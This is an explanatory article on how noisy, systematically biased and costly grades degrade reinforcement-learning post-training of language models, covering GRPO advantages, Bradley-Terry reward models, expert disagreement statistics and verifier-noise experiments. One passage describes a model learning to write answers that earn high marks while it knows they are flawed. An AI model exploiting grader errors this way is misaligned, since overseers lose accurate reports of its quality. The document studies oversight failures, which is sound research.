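# Noisy, systematically biased and expensive oversight signals: how each degrades training on hard tasks

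## What is an oversight signal, and in what three ways does it fail on hard tasks?

A large language model learns most of what it knows by predicting text. Developers then shape how it uses that knowledge in a later stage called post-training, much of which consists of grading. The model answers a question, a person or a program grades the answer, and an algorithm changes the model to make answers like the highly graded ones more likely. The oversight signal is the grades, preferences or labels that drive this process.

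The grader can be a crowd worker, a professor of chemistry, a program that compares a final number with an answer key, a second AI model, or a laboratory experiment. An automated grader that accepts or rejects outputs is called a verifier. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions. For a language model, the actions are words.

School arithmetic is quick to grade and the grades are nearly always right, but a new mathematical proof or a plan for a drug trial takes a long time to grade, and competent people reach different verdicts. Knowing exactly where grades enter training helps explain what bad grades do to a model.

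### One training step

In reinforcement learning, a model (the policy) tries something, receives a numerical grade (the reward), and shifts towards whatever scored higher. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a widely used version for language models.

A step begins with a prompt, say a competition mathematics problem. The policy writes several answers to it, which differ because the model picks each word partly at random. Call the number of answers G. A grader then scores each one, giving r₁ to r_G. In the simplest case, which Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes for mathematics and code, a correct answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. From the scores the algorithm computes an advantage for each output:

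Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The numerator is the output's score minus the group average, and the denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's scores are. Suppose the policy writes eight answers, of which two are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the words of the above-average outputs more likely and the words of the others less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Two mechanisms keep the update small. An output stops contributing to the update once its probability has moved a set distance in the desired direction, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference model. The algorithm then repeats the process with the next prompt.

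An advantage therefore compares an answer with the others sampled for the same prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the policy becomes more like the answers that the grader marked correct and less like the rest of the group. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques for reasoning, likewise attributes the method's effectiveness to its emphasis on differences among outputs for one prompt. When all eight answers earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that step. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, reports that such groups are common even with a correct verifier.

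Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes a larger advantage, which matters on hard tasks. If only one answer in eight scores 1, its advantage is +2.65, compared with +1 for each correct answer if four do. A single success on a hard problem is therefore strongly reinforced, but so is a single wrong answer that the grader accepted by mistake. With finer scores, the division can also magnify trivial differences. Four equally good essays scored 7.1, 7.0, 7.2 and 6.9 get advantages between −1.34 and +1.34, as large as if the scores had been 71, 70, 72 and 69. One variant, Dr. GRPO, keeps the subtraction but omits the division. Lambert notes that this gives less weight to the rare correct answer to a hard question.

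### When a model supplies the grades

Most tasks people want a language model to do have no answer key, and people cannot read every output of a training run. Developers usually collect a limited set of human judgments and train a reward model to predict how people would judge the other outputs.

The human judgments are typically comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. The reward model assigns each answer a score, and the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores to the choices:

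P(annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two scores. If one answer scores one point higher than the other, the annotator has a 73% chance of picking it; if it scores two points higher, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the annotator's choice. It is 0.13 if the preferred answer scored two points higher than the other and 2.13 if it scored two points lower. After training, the reward model replaces the annotator and scores each new output of the policy.

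If 73 of 100 annotators prefer one answer and 27 prefer the other, this fit reflects their disagreement as a modest gap of about one point between the answers' scores. But if nearly all of them prefer the longer answer because it looks more thorough, the fit produces a wide gap, and nothing in the data distinguishes length from quality.

### The given reward and the true reward

The given reward, R, is the number that enters the advantage formula, whatever its source. It stands in for the true reward, R*, the grade the output deserves by the intended standard. The notation follows *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, which Anthropic's Alignment Science team published in January 2025. In its example, R reflects the answers that fallible human annotators judge correct, and R* reflects the answers that are correct.

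R* is usually unavailable during training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical perfect verifier that is often too expensive or technically infeasible to use, so developers use a cheaper, imperfect one instead. Researchers then can't measure the gap between R and R*, because that requires R*. Egashira, Vero and colleagues therefore trained models on sums that are easy to check, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They deliberately corrupted the grades and tracked both the average reward the model received and the average reward it deserved. Much of the controlled evidence on bad grades comes from similar experiments on easily checked tasks.

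R* also depends partly on a choice. Gupta and Joshi point out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a success if the designer cares about answers and a false positive if the designer cares about reasoning. On matters of taste, there may be no correct grade until someone chooses a target. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) chose the average judgment of a given demographic group as the target for rating the toxicity of online comments. An individual estimate can then be right or wrong relative to that average.

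Anthropic grants that a gap between R and R* may not matter for training in some cases. It worries about a model that predicts human error well enough to identify when R and R* will differ, and compares this to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher. Such a student can learn to write answers that earn high marks but that the student knows are flawed. An exploitable error is one that favours the output and that the policy can learn to trigger.

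### Three difficulties at the frontier of knowledge

The same document lists what goes wrong with oversight as tasks approach or pass the limits of human knowledge. Grades may become noisy, because experts disagree on the correct solution even though they agree that an objectively correct one exists. Grades may also contain systematic errors, for instance from human overseers' mistakes. Finally, they may become too expensive to collect in sufficient quantity, because they depend on specialist labour or on costly procedures such as experiments.

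The oversight signal for a single output can be noisy, systematically biased and expensive at once. Suppose a model proposes a route for synthesising a new compound. Two chemists disagree about whether the fourth step will work, and both overrate the route as a whole because it resembles a famous synthesis they learned as students. A laboratory test would settle the matter, but it takes three weeks, and there are ten thousand more routes to evaluate in the training run.

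Egashira and colleagues distinguish noise, or random error, from systematic error. An error is random if, given the true reward, it does not depend on the question or the output. For example, a verifier that flips one verdict in five at random makes random errors. A systematic error depends on what the question and the output contain. A program that compares strings and rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2" makes the same mistake every time that case arises. The distinction matters because the policy changes during training. Random error rates stay constant as it changes, but systematic error rates can rise or fall as the policy writes more or fewer of the outputs that trigger the errors.

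Disagreement between experts can be random or systematic error, depending on who grades what as well as on the experts themselves. Suppose one of the chemists distrusts enzymes and marks down every route that uses them. If routes are assigned at random among a hundred graders with varied tastes, this quirk adds random error. If the same chemist grades the whole training run, it is a systematic error, as regular as the string-matching program's.

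### Separating bias, noise and price

A little algebra shows how the three difficulties differ. Write the grade that grader j gives to one output as

grade = R* + b + eⱼ

where b is an error that all the graders share on this output and eⱼ is grader j's own error. The individual errors average zero and have variance σ², meaning that σ is their typical size. Now average the grades of n graders. The average misses the truth by b plus the mean of the individual errors. Squaring this and taking the expected value gives the mean squared error:

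MSE = b² + σ²/n

The cross term vanishes because the individual errors average to zero. Disagreement contributes σ²/n, which shrinks as graders are added, while systematic error contributes b², which does not depend on n. Cost affects the error indirectly by limiting n. At a price c per grade, a budget B buys B/c grades, which must be spread over all the outputs that need them.

Suppose experts grade on a ten-point scale and charge $200 per grade. They all share an error of one point (b = 1), and their individual errors are typically two points (σ = 2). The developer has $80,000, enough for 400 grades.

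| Grades per output | Mean squared error | Cost per output | Outputs within $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | $200 | 400 |
| 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | $800 | 100 |
| 16 | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | $3,200 | 25 |
| 400 | 1 + 0.01 = 1.01 | $80,000 | 1 |

Adding graders cannot bring the error below 1, and each additional grader reduces it by less. Going from one grade to four costs another $600 per output and reduces the error by 3, while going from four to sixteen costs another $2,400 and reduces it by only 0.75. GRPO requires a group of outputs for each prompt, and every output in the group has to be graded. At eight outputs per prompt, $80,000 pays for 50 prompts if each output gets one grade, but only three if each gets sixteen.

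The formula rests on assumptions that real graders strain. It takes one value of b for each output, common to everyone who grades it, though b may differ from output to output. It also takes the individual errors to be independent of one another, and this is the weaker point. Experts read the same textbooks, and annotators work from the same instructions. A more general version by Amin and colleagues allows the individual errors to correlate. If γ is the correlation between any two graders' errors, then

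MSE = b² + γσ² + (1 − γ)σ²/n

and the middle term is a second floor that more graders cannot remove. With γ = 0.25 in the worked example, a single grade still gives an error of 5, but sixteen give 2.19 instead of 1.25, and the limit is 2 instead of 1.

The researchers used 120 online comments, each rated for toxicity by at least 50 members of a target group, and took the group's average rating as the truth. Other people, who had not seen the ratings, estimated what share of the group would find each comment toxic. The researchers then drew panels of one to ten of these estimates and compared each panel's average with the truth. As the human panels grew, their accuracy improved quickly at first and soon levelled off. The numbers do not apply to hard technical work, because the target here is an opinion, but the early plateau is roughly what we would expect if the estimators shared an error.

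Independence also fails when the n grades come from fewer than n people. A grader's error includes general harshness, a reaction to particular kinds of work, and the mood of the day. If one expert grades the same output sixteen times, only the effect of mood averages out. The harshness and the reaction to that kind of work affect every grade, so they are part of b for that training run.

Low scatter, however, helps a lot when money is short. A grader with the same one-point bias as the experts but a random error of only half a point would reach a mean squared error of 1.25 with a single grade, the same as a panel of sixteen experts. In the toxicity study, for women, one of the groups studied, a single estimate from a language model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. The model's estimates had some bias, but they varied little, while the ratings of individual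 women varied widely. The women's ratings had no bias by construction, since their average defined the truth.

### Why equal harshness does no harm

The mean squared error measures how far grades are from the truth. But training subtracts the group average from each grade before using it, which removes part of the error.

If four outputs to one prompt deserve 6, 7, 8 and 9, a harsh grader who takes two points off each gives 4, 5, 6 and 7. The group average also falls by two, from 7.5 to 5.5, and the spread does not change. The advantages are therefore −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 in both cases, and the policy receives the same update. In general, output i's grade minus the group average equals its true reward minus the average true reward, plus its bias bᵢ minus the average bias, plus a remainder from the individual errors. If the bias is the same for every output in the group, the bias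 terms cancel.

Another grader scores three of the outputs fairly but takes four points off the fourth, the best, because it is terse. The grades are 6, 7, 8 and 5. The output that deserved the largest advantage now has the lowest, −1.34, so training makes it less likely. This grader distorts what the policy learns and the harsh one does not, even though the harsh one took off eight points in total, because only errors that differ between outputs of the same prompt have that effect.

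Other kinds of grade behave similarly. Lambert notes that adding a constant to every score changes no preference predicted by the Bradley–Terry formula, because the formula depends only on the gap between two scores. With accept-or-reject grades, the harmless part is a constant rate of false acceptance. If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, whatever they contain, a wrong answer earns 0.2 on average and a right one 0.9. Gupta and Joshi show that subtracting the group average removes the 0.2 they have in common. The remaining gap, known as Youden's J, is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier.

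The cancellation can fail when grades reach the bottom of the scale. If four outputs deserve 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the grader takes off three points but cannot go below zero, the grades are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which erases the differences among the three weaker outputs. On hard tasks, where most outputs are poor, a strict grader can easily give every output in a group the same grade.

Having the same person grade the whole group also matters, because examiners differ a good deal in severity. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) reports marks from 20 human graders of computer-science exams whose average awarded totals spanned 6.55 points. Part of that span may reflect differences in student ability, because each pair of graders marked its own batch of 55 to 60. The differences within pairs are firmer evidence, since both members marked the same scripts. The average gap within a pair ranged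 from −2.75 to +3.11 points, and in six of the ten pairs it was too large to attribute to chance. If two equally good outputs were split between the members of the most divergent pair, one would on average score about three points higher, and GRPO would reinforce it as if it were better.

If the same graders score every output to a prompt, their harshness cancels out when the outputs are compared, at no extra cost. *CyclicJudge* (2026), which analyses panels of AI judges, proves that when one set of judges scores everything, their average bias adds the same constant to every score. A preference that all the judges share, such as a dislike of terse answers, does not cancel out, because it changes the scores of only some outputs.

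The same reasoning changes the floor in the worked example. For the difference between two outputs, each with n independent grades, the mean squared error is

(b₁ − b₂)² + 2σ²/n

If the experts overrate both outputs by one point, the first term is zero, and the error of the comparison falls from 8 with one grade per output to 0.5 with sixteen, then approaches zero as more grades are added. If they instead overrate one output by a point and underrate the other by a point, each output's squared bias is the same, but the error of the comparison can never fall below 4.

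## How much do experts disagree on hard tasks, and what does their disagreement mean?

In the worked example above, we assumed a typical error of two points. Researchers can't measure such errors directly on hard tasks, but they can have two qualified graders judge the same work and count how often their verdicts match.

In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested its own reviewers by sending a random 10% of submissions to two committees that did not know about each other. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees reached opposite decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half (50.6%). The overall disagreement rate is lower because each committee accepted only about 22.7% of the papers, so most of their agreement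 consisted of rejecting the same ones.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two committees that accepted 22.7% of papers by lottery would still agree 64.9% of the time, because both would usually say no. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, takes that baseline into account:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For NeurIPS 2021 it is (0.770 − 0.649) / (1 − 0.649) = 0.34, so the committees' agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

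The conference had run the same kind of experiment in 2014. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, which works out to a kappa of 0.31. The 882 papers in the later experiment include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and these count as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, and kappa is 0.31, the same as in 2014.

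Kappa can fall far below percentage agreement when nearly every verdict is the same. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), two scientists assessed whether each of 568 points from human reviews of papers in Nature-family journals was correct. They agreed on 84.7% of the points, yet kappa was only 0.12. These figures imply chance agreement of about 83%, which is what we would expect if each scientist called nine points in ten correct. Gwet's AC1, a statistic that assumes little chance agreement when one verdict dominates, is 0.81 for the same data.

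A second scientist would change about 15% of the labels, and the low kappa shows that the scientists hardly agree on which few points are faulty. Kappa is often more informative than the percentage for training, because the policy learns from differences between outputs for the same prompt.

### Agreement in medicine, office work and law

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of chatbots' medical answers. Physicians read a conversation and an answer, then decided whether the answer met a written criterion, such as seeking missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, most of which had two graders.

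*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, covers work such as spreadsheets, reports and slide decks from 44 occupations. On 220 tasks, three professionals from the relevant occupation compared each AI output with a human expert's version, both unlabeled. Each grader gave a score H of 1 if the AI's work was better, 0 if the human's was, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders, defined as the average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|, was 70.8%, with a tie against a win counting as half an agreement.

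They considered ordinary kappa a poor fit for ordered verdicts and did not report how much agreement to expect by chance. If a share w of verdicts are wins for the AI, t are ties and l are losses, chance agreement with partial credit for near misses is 1 − 2wl − t(1 − t), which is never below 50%. A weighted kappa that gives the same partial credit is therefore at most 0.42.

Experts agree far more when the criteria leave little room for judgment. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, raters checked outputs against items such as computed values, tolerances and required fields. Pairs of raters agreed 99.8% of the time.

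| Work graded | Verdicts per item | Agreement | Chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021, 882 papers | 2 committees | 77.0% | 64.9% | 0.34 |
| NeurIPS 2014, 166 papers | 2 committees | 74.1% | 62.5% | 0.31 |
| HealthBench, 29,511 cases | usually 2 physicians | 77.5% | 65% | 0.36 |
| GDPval, 220 tasks | 3 professionals | 70.8% | at least 50% | at most 0.42 |
| Points in journal reviews, 568 | 2 scientists | 84.7% | 83% | 0.12 |
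| *MKA*, objective checks | 3 raters | 99.8% | 55% | above 0.99 |

The chance levels for HealthBench and *MKA* follow from the share of passes in each, 77% and 66%.

Experts also disagree when they score work on a scale. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts audited 75 software "skills" for medical research agents and gave the same rank to only 37.3% of them. Their scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.30, where 1 means identical scores and 0 means no agreement beyond chance. Predicting which research will be good seems even harder. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reanalysed expert ratings of 98 research proposals, most of which had two ratings. When the researchers split each proposal's raters into two halves and compared their ratings, the correlation was 0.26 for novelty and 0.12 for feasibility, where chance gives 0.

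Some agreement figures are high partly because of how agreement is defined. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts appraised 24 cancer papers, and at least two of them chose the same answer to 92% of the multiple-choice questions. On a yes-or-no question, at least two of three people must agree. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of graders, was 0.34.

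Legal experts agreed closely in one study and poorly in another. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the highest and lowest marks that blind reviewers gave the same solution differed by 23.9 raw points on average, equivalent to several grades. Lawyers in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) worked from a detailed list of the issues in each case and reached an alpha of 0.87. The comparison suggests that disagreement depends on what graders have to decide as well as on how good they are, but it doesn't prove that the list produced the agreement, because the tasks also differed.

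### Four causes of a split verdict

In describing noisy grades, Anthropic assumes that a correct solution exists. Experts can disagree even then, because they make slips or the question is too hard. Vague questions and differing values can divide them just as much, but in those cases there may be no correct solution.

Some disagreement comes from slips and limited attention, as when a grader skips a line, misreads a unit or tires late in the day. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists limited attention among the sources of human error in training signals. The clearest evidence comes from asking the same person twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-read biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding in breast tissue, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. In another study, agreement on such cases was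 48%. People who contradict themselves that often will contradict each other even if they hold identical views. Averaging removes these errors as long as the graders make them independently.

**Some questions are too hard for the reviewer.** A proof is either valid or not, but a reviewer may be unable to tell in the time available and may have to guess. Averaging helps if the guesses are right more often than wrong. Suppose every comparison in GDPval has a correct verdict, with no ties, the AI's work is better half the time, and graders disagree only because they make independent errors. Two graders who are each right with probability q agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 70.8% agreement implies that each is right 82% of the time. A majority of three would be right 92% of the time. But if most graders make the same plausible mistake, adding graders makes the majority more likely to be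 wrong.

Graders may disagree because an underspecified question or rubric lets them answer different questions. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners marked the same 15 essay answers. They agreed much less than a panel of three AI judges did, but the gap came from three answers about a point the regulation does not address. On the other 12, agreement (alpha) was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the AI panel.

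HealthBench found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. A separate group of physicians had tagged some of its prompts by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous, and only 13.4% of cases where the medicine was uncertain. Perhaps doctors who can't settle a medical question can still agree on whether an answer handles the uncertainty well. The tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Rewriting an ambiguous question removes the cause of the disagreement, while averaging the grades gives a stable blend of answers to several different questions.

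Annotators can disagree because their values differ or because relevant circumstances are unstated. For example, one may want practical advice and another sympathy. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, give an example of this kind, in which both responses are reasonable. They assume that one of the two is the true preference and treat choices of the other as noise, at a rate that varies from item to item. That assumption suits a developer who has decided which quality should take priority. Otherwise, adding annotators only measures the split more precisely. Their average is a correct grade only if someone has chosen it as the target, as Amin and colleagues did for toxicity.

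The NeurIPS organisers asked chairs why two committees had reached different decisions on the same paper, and received feedback on 99 of the 203 such papers. In 48% of responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right. Some of the disputes were about how much a contribution was worth. In others, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or close earlier work that the other had missed.

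### When the dissenter is right

Four of the duplicated papers show the danger of counting votes. For each paper, one committee recommended acceptance, in one case as a spotlight, a distinction for stronger papers. The other committee found a flaw that the organisers judged fatal, and the organisers rejected all four papers.

With only two committees, each disagreement was a tie. But suppose a paper's proof contains a gap that any one committee has a 30% chance of finding. A single committee accepts the paper 70% of the time, a majority of three accepts it 78% of the time, and a majority of nine 90%. Adding committees makes the decision more predictable but more often wrong. Averaging scores fails in the same way, because many high scores outweigh a few low ones. But a committee that finds the gap can show it to the others, and one careful check may then settle whether the gap is real.

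In two further cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was serious enough to reject the paper, so pointing to the flaw could not settle the dispute. The organisers accepted both papers on conditions that the two committees worked out together. Showing each side the other's reasons can therefore help show why a verdict was split. One side should change its mind if it made a slip or missed a fact, but both may accept all the facts and still disagree if they apply different standards.

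AISI lists two open research questions about whether raters should discuss their views before rating and whether confident raters should get more weight. Confidence weighting would have helped with the four flawed papers only if the committee that found the flaw was also more confident.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Differing values have a further effect when a developer trains a reward model on comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influences an annotator's choice but that the reward model never receives, such as the annotator's income. The reward model must still give each answer a single score, so the fit has to combine the conflicting choices somehow. They prove that it ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century:

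Borda(a) = the average, over the other answers b, of P(a preferred to b)

An answer's Borda count is its average win rate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. An answer with a higher score always has a higher average predicted win rate, so the scores end up in the same order as the observed averages. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. Real reward models have neither, so their rankings only approximate the Borda ranking.

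Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem using the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose eight users in ten are well off and two are not, and they value three answers as follows.

| Answer | Value to each of 8 well-off users | Value to each of 2 low-income users | Average value | Borda count |
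|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no mention of grants | 6 | 0 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| B: a paragraph on grants | 5 | 10 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| C: mostly about grants | 4 | 9 | 5.0 | 0.1 |

Answer A beats each of the others in 80% of comparisons, so its Borda count is 0.8. B beats A 20% of the time and always beats C, so its Borda count is 0.6. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these win rates gives scores of 0 for A, −0.7 for B and −2.6 for C. The policy therefore learns to leave out the grants, although A has the lowest average value of the three. The fit also predicts that A beats B 67% of the time and C 93% of the time. These predictions average exactly 80%, but the actual rate is 80% against each.

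More data would not help, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much. If the low-income users had valued A, B and C at 5, 7 and 6.5, every comparison would have come out the same, but A would have had the highest average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone. They also show that preference learning does rank answers by average value if annotators' deviations from the average are random and have the same distribution for every answer. Slips can meet that condition, but differences in income generally do not.

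The Borda count can also rank one option first when a majority prefers another. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three people rank blue above red above green, and two rank red above green above blue. Blue gets three votes against each of the other colours, for a total of six. Red gets two votes against blue and five against green, for a total of seven, so red comes first although most people's favourite is blue. Halpern and colleagues note that developers commonly keep only the majority verdict for each pair before fitting. The fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many pairwise contests they win, so blue comes first.

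Near-copies of an answer can change the result too. If the chatbot's training data contain four slightly different versions of C, B beats all four, and its average win rate rises to (0.2 + 4)/5 = 0.84. A stays at 0.8, so B ranks first, though nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models readily produce such paraphrases.

How much average value can this cost? *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives an upper limit for annotators whose private values lie between 0 and 1 and who choose at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The best answer's average value is at most

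(β/2 × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β))²

times that of the Borda winner, where β measures how closely choices follow values. The limit is 1.17 for β = 1 and 6.4 for β = 5. It grows as annotators become more decisive, because a decisive annotator makes the same choice whether the difference is small or large.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also found the effect of hidden context in real data. They used a public dataset in which annotators had compared chatbot answers for helpfulness in one half and for harmlessness in the other. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for a standard model trained on both halves. The researchers then trained a model that gives each answer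 a range of possible scores, and marked down answers with a wide range. One version of this method reduced the figure to 13.4%, while its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the standard model.

### What high agreement does not show

In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, there were 24 papers on which two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions. Anyone who saw only one committee would have seen no sign of disagreement. If each paper had a correct decision, one of the two committees was wrong on each, despite being unanimous.

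Agreement among graders may partly reflect shared mistakes. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers based on the number of references in each. The committees would agree perfectly, but their decisions would still be wrong. Graders who work from the same faulty answer key can also agree with each other and be wrong.

The same difficulty affects statistical estimates of quality. Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 review score into a part common to all of a paper's reviewers, the reviewer's general harshness, and the reviewer's individual opinion of the paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so after removing harshness, about half of the variation was individual opinion. They call the common part objective quality, but in the earlier notation it is R* + b, the true reward plus any error the reviewers share. Among accepted papers, scores had no significant correlation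 with citations seven years later (0.05, for 414 papers). Citations are a rough measure of merit, and the comparison excludes rejected papers, for which scores and citations did correlate. Even so, the result is a reason not to equate the common part with merit.

AI graders can agree for reasons that have little to do with the work. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) measured the similarity between reviews of the same paper across 60 papers. The average was 0.81 for human reviews and 0.88 for AI reviews. But the AI reviewers also wrote very similar reviews of different papers, often with identical phrases, whereas human reviews of different papers had a similarity of only 0.47. Some of the AI reviewers' agreement about a paper therefore didn't depend on what it contained.

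## What does random error in the grades do to training?

Experts who slip or guess when they grade add random error to the oversight signal. These errors weaken the average training signal over many outputs but don't change its direction. On hard tasks, a training run may need far more outputs before that average can be distinguished from the noise.

### Why the average update keeps its direction

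Suppose a verifier accepts a share *a* of wrong outputs and rejects a share *b* of right ones. The true reward R* is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. The average given reward is then

E[R | R*] = a + (1 − a − b) × R* = a + J × R*

Here J = 1 − a − b is Youden's J, the average gap in reward between right and wrong outputs. Subtracting the group average removes a and leaves

E[R − group average] = J × (R* − group average of R*)

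In a group of eight answers, two of them right, a perfect verifier scores each right answer 0.75 above the group average and each wrong one 0.25 below it. If the verifier rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, J is 0.8 and these differences shrink, on average, to 0.6 above and 0.2 below.

Each output moves the model's parameters in proportion to its advantage, so if every advantage shrinks by a fifth, the update shrinks by a fifth and keeps the same direction. This doesn't hold if error rates depend on what an output contains, because some wrong outputs then get higher rewards on average than others.

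### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens over a whole training run. Their simplest model follows a single prompt. Let w be the probability that the policy answers it wrongly. With GRPO, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the given rewards. An update lowers the logit of w (the logarithm of its odds) in proportion to this gap times w(1 − w), because the policy learns from the comparison only if it produces both kinds of answer. A given change in the logit then changes w itself by w(1 − w) times as much, since probabilities close to 0 or 1 are hard to move. Together these give

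dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × [w(1 − w)]²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer. If J is zero, the policy only drifts at random. If J is negative, the verifier favours wrong answers on average, and training makes them more common until they take over.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They randomly flipped unit-test verdicts, separately for each output, and did five training runs per setting, each making two passes through the data. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

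| False positives | False negatives | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The sign of J had the predicted effect, though the collapse in the last row may have a second cause. Rad and colleagues note that their software gave zero reward to answers cut off at the length limit. If a deteriorating model writes longer answers, this rule adds false negatives and lowers J further.

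The two settings with J = 0.3 also differ, with false positives doing more damage than false negatives. At the model's initial success rate, a verifier with no false positives rewards only right answers, but with a 70% false positive rate, 17% of the rewarded answers are right.

### Does noise change where training ends?

According to the equation, w falls to zero for any positive J. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate" because noise determines how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. They estimate that training at J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps to follow the same path.

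However, the slowdown grows as training goes on. Their equations imply that, late in training, the error rate falls as 1/t² with a perfect verifier, but only as 1/t if the verifier sometimes rejects right answers. Reaching a 1% error rate then takes about 10 times as long as reaching 10%, compared with about three times as long under perfect grading. Their experiment stopped after 1,410 steps, so it cannot confirm that noisy and clean runs end at the same point, and they say they remain agnostic about the end points. By then, the model had made 73% of the clean gain with J = 0.7, and 40% or 23% with J = 0.3. These shares are roughly what we would expect if noise determines the speed of training and every run stops at the same time.

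The claim about end points also assumes small steps, a policy that sometimes succeeds at the start, and no penalty for moving away from the reference model. When developers include this penalty, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, it pulls the policy back with strength β, and training settles where the pull balances the reward. Noise weakens the reward but not the pull. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that with β fixed, noise always lowers the success rate at which GRPO settles. Rad and colleagues also find that the end point depends on J once they add the penalty.

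In Dr. GRPO, the variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, the log-odds of a right answer settle at those of the reference model plus J/β. If the reference model succeeds 10% of the time and β is 0.25, the policy settles at 86% with perfect grades, 73% with J = 0.8 and 35% with J = 0.4. With a much weaker KL penalty, β = 0.05, it exceeds 99% in all three cases. Noise that slows training therefore also makes the final model worse only if the KL penalty is strong relative to J.

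### An earlier result from image classification

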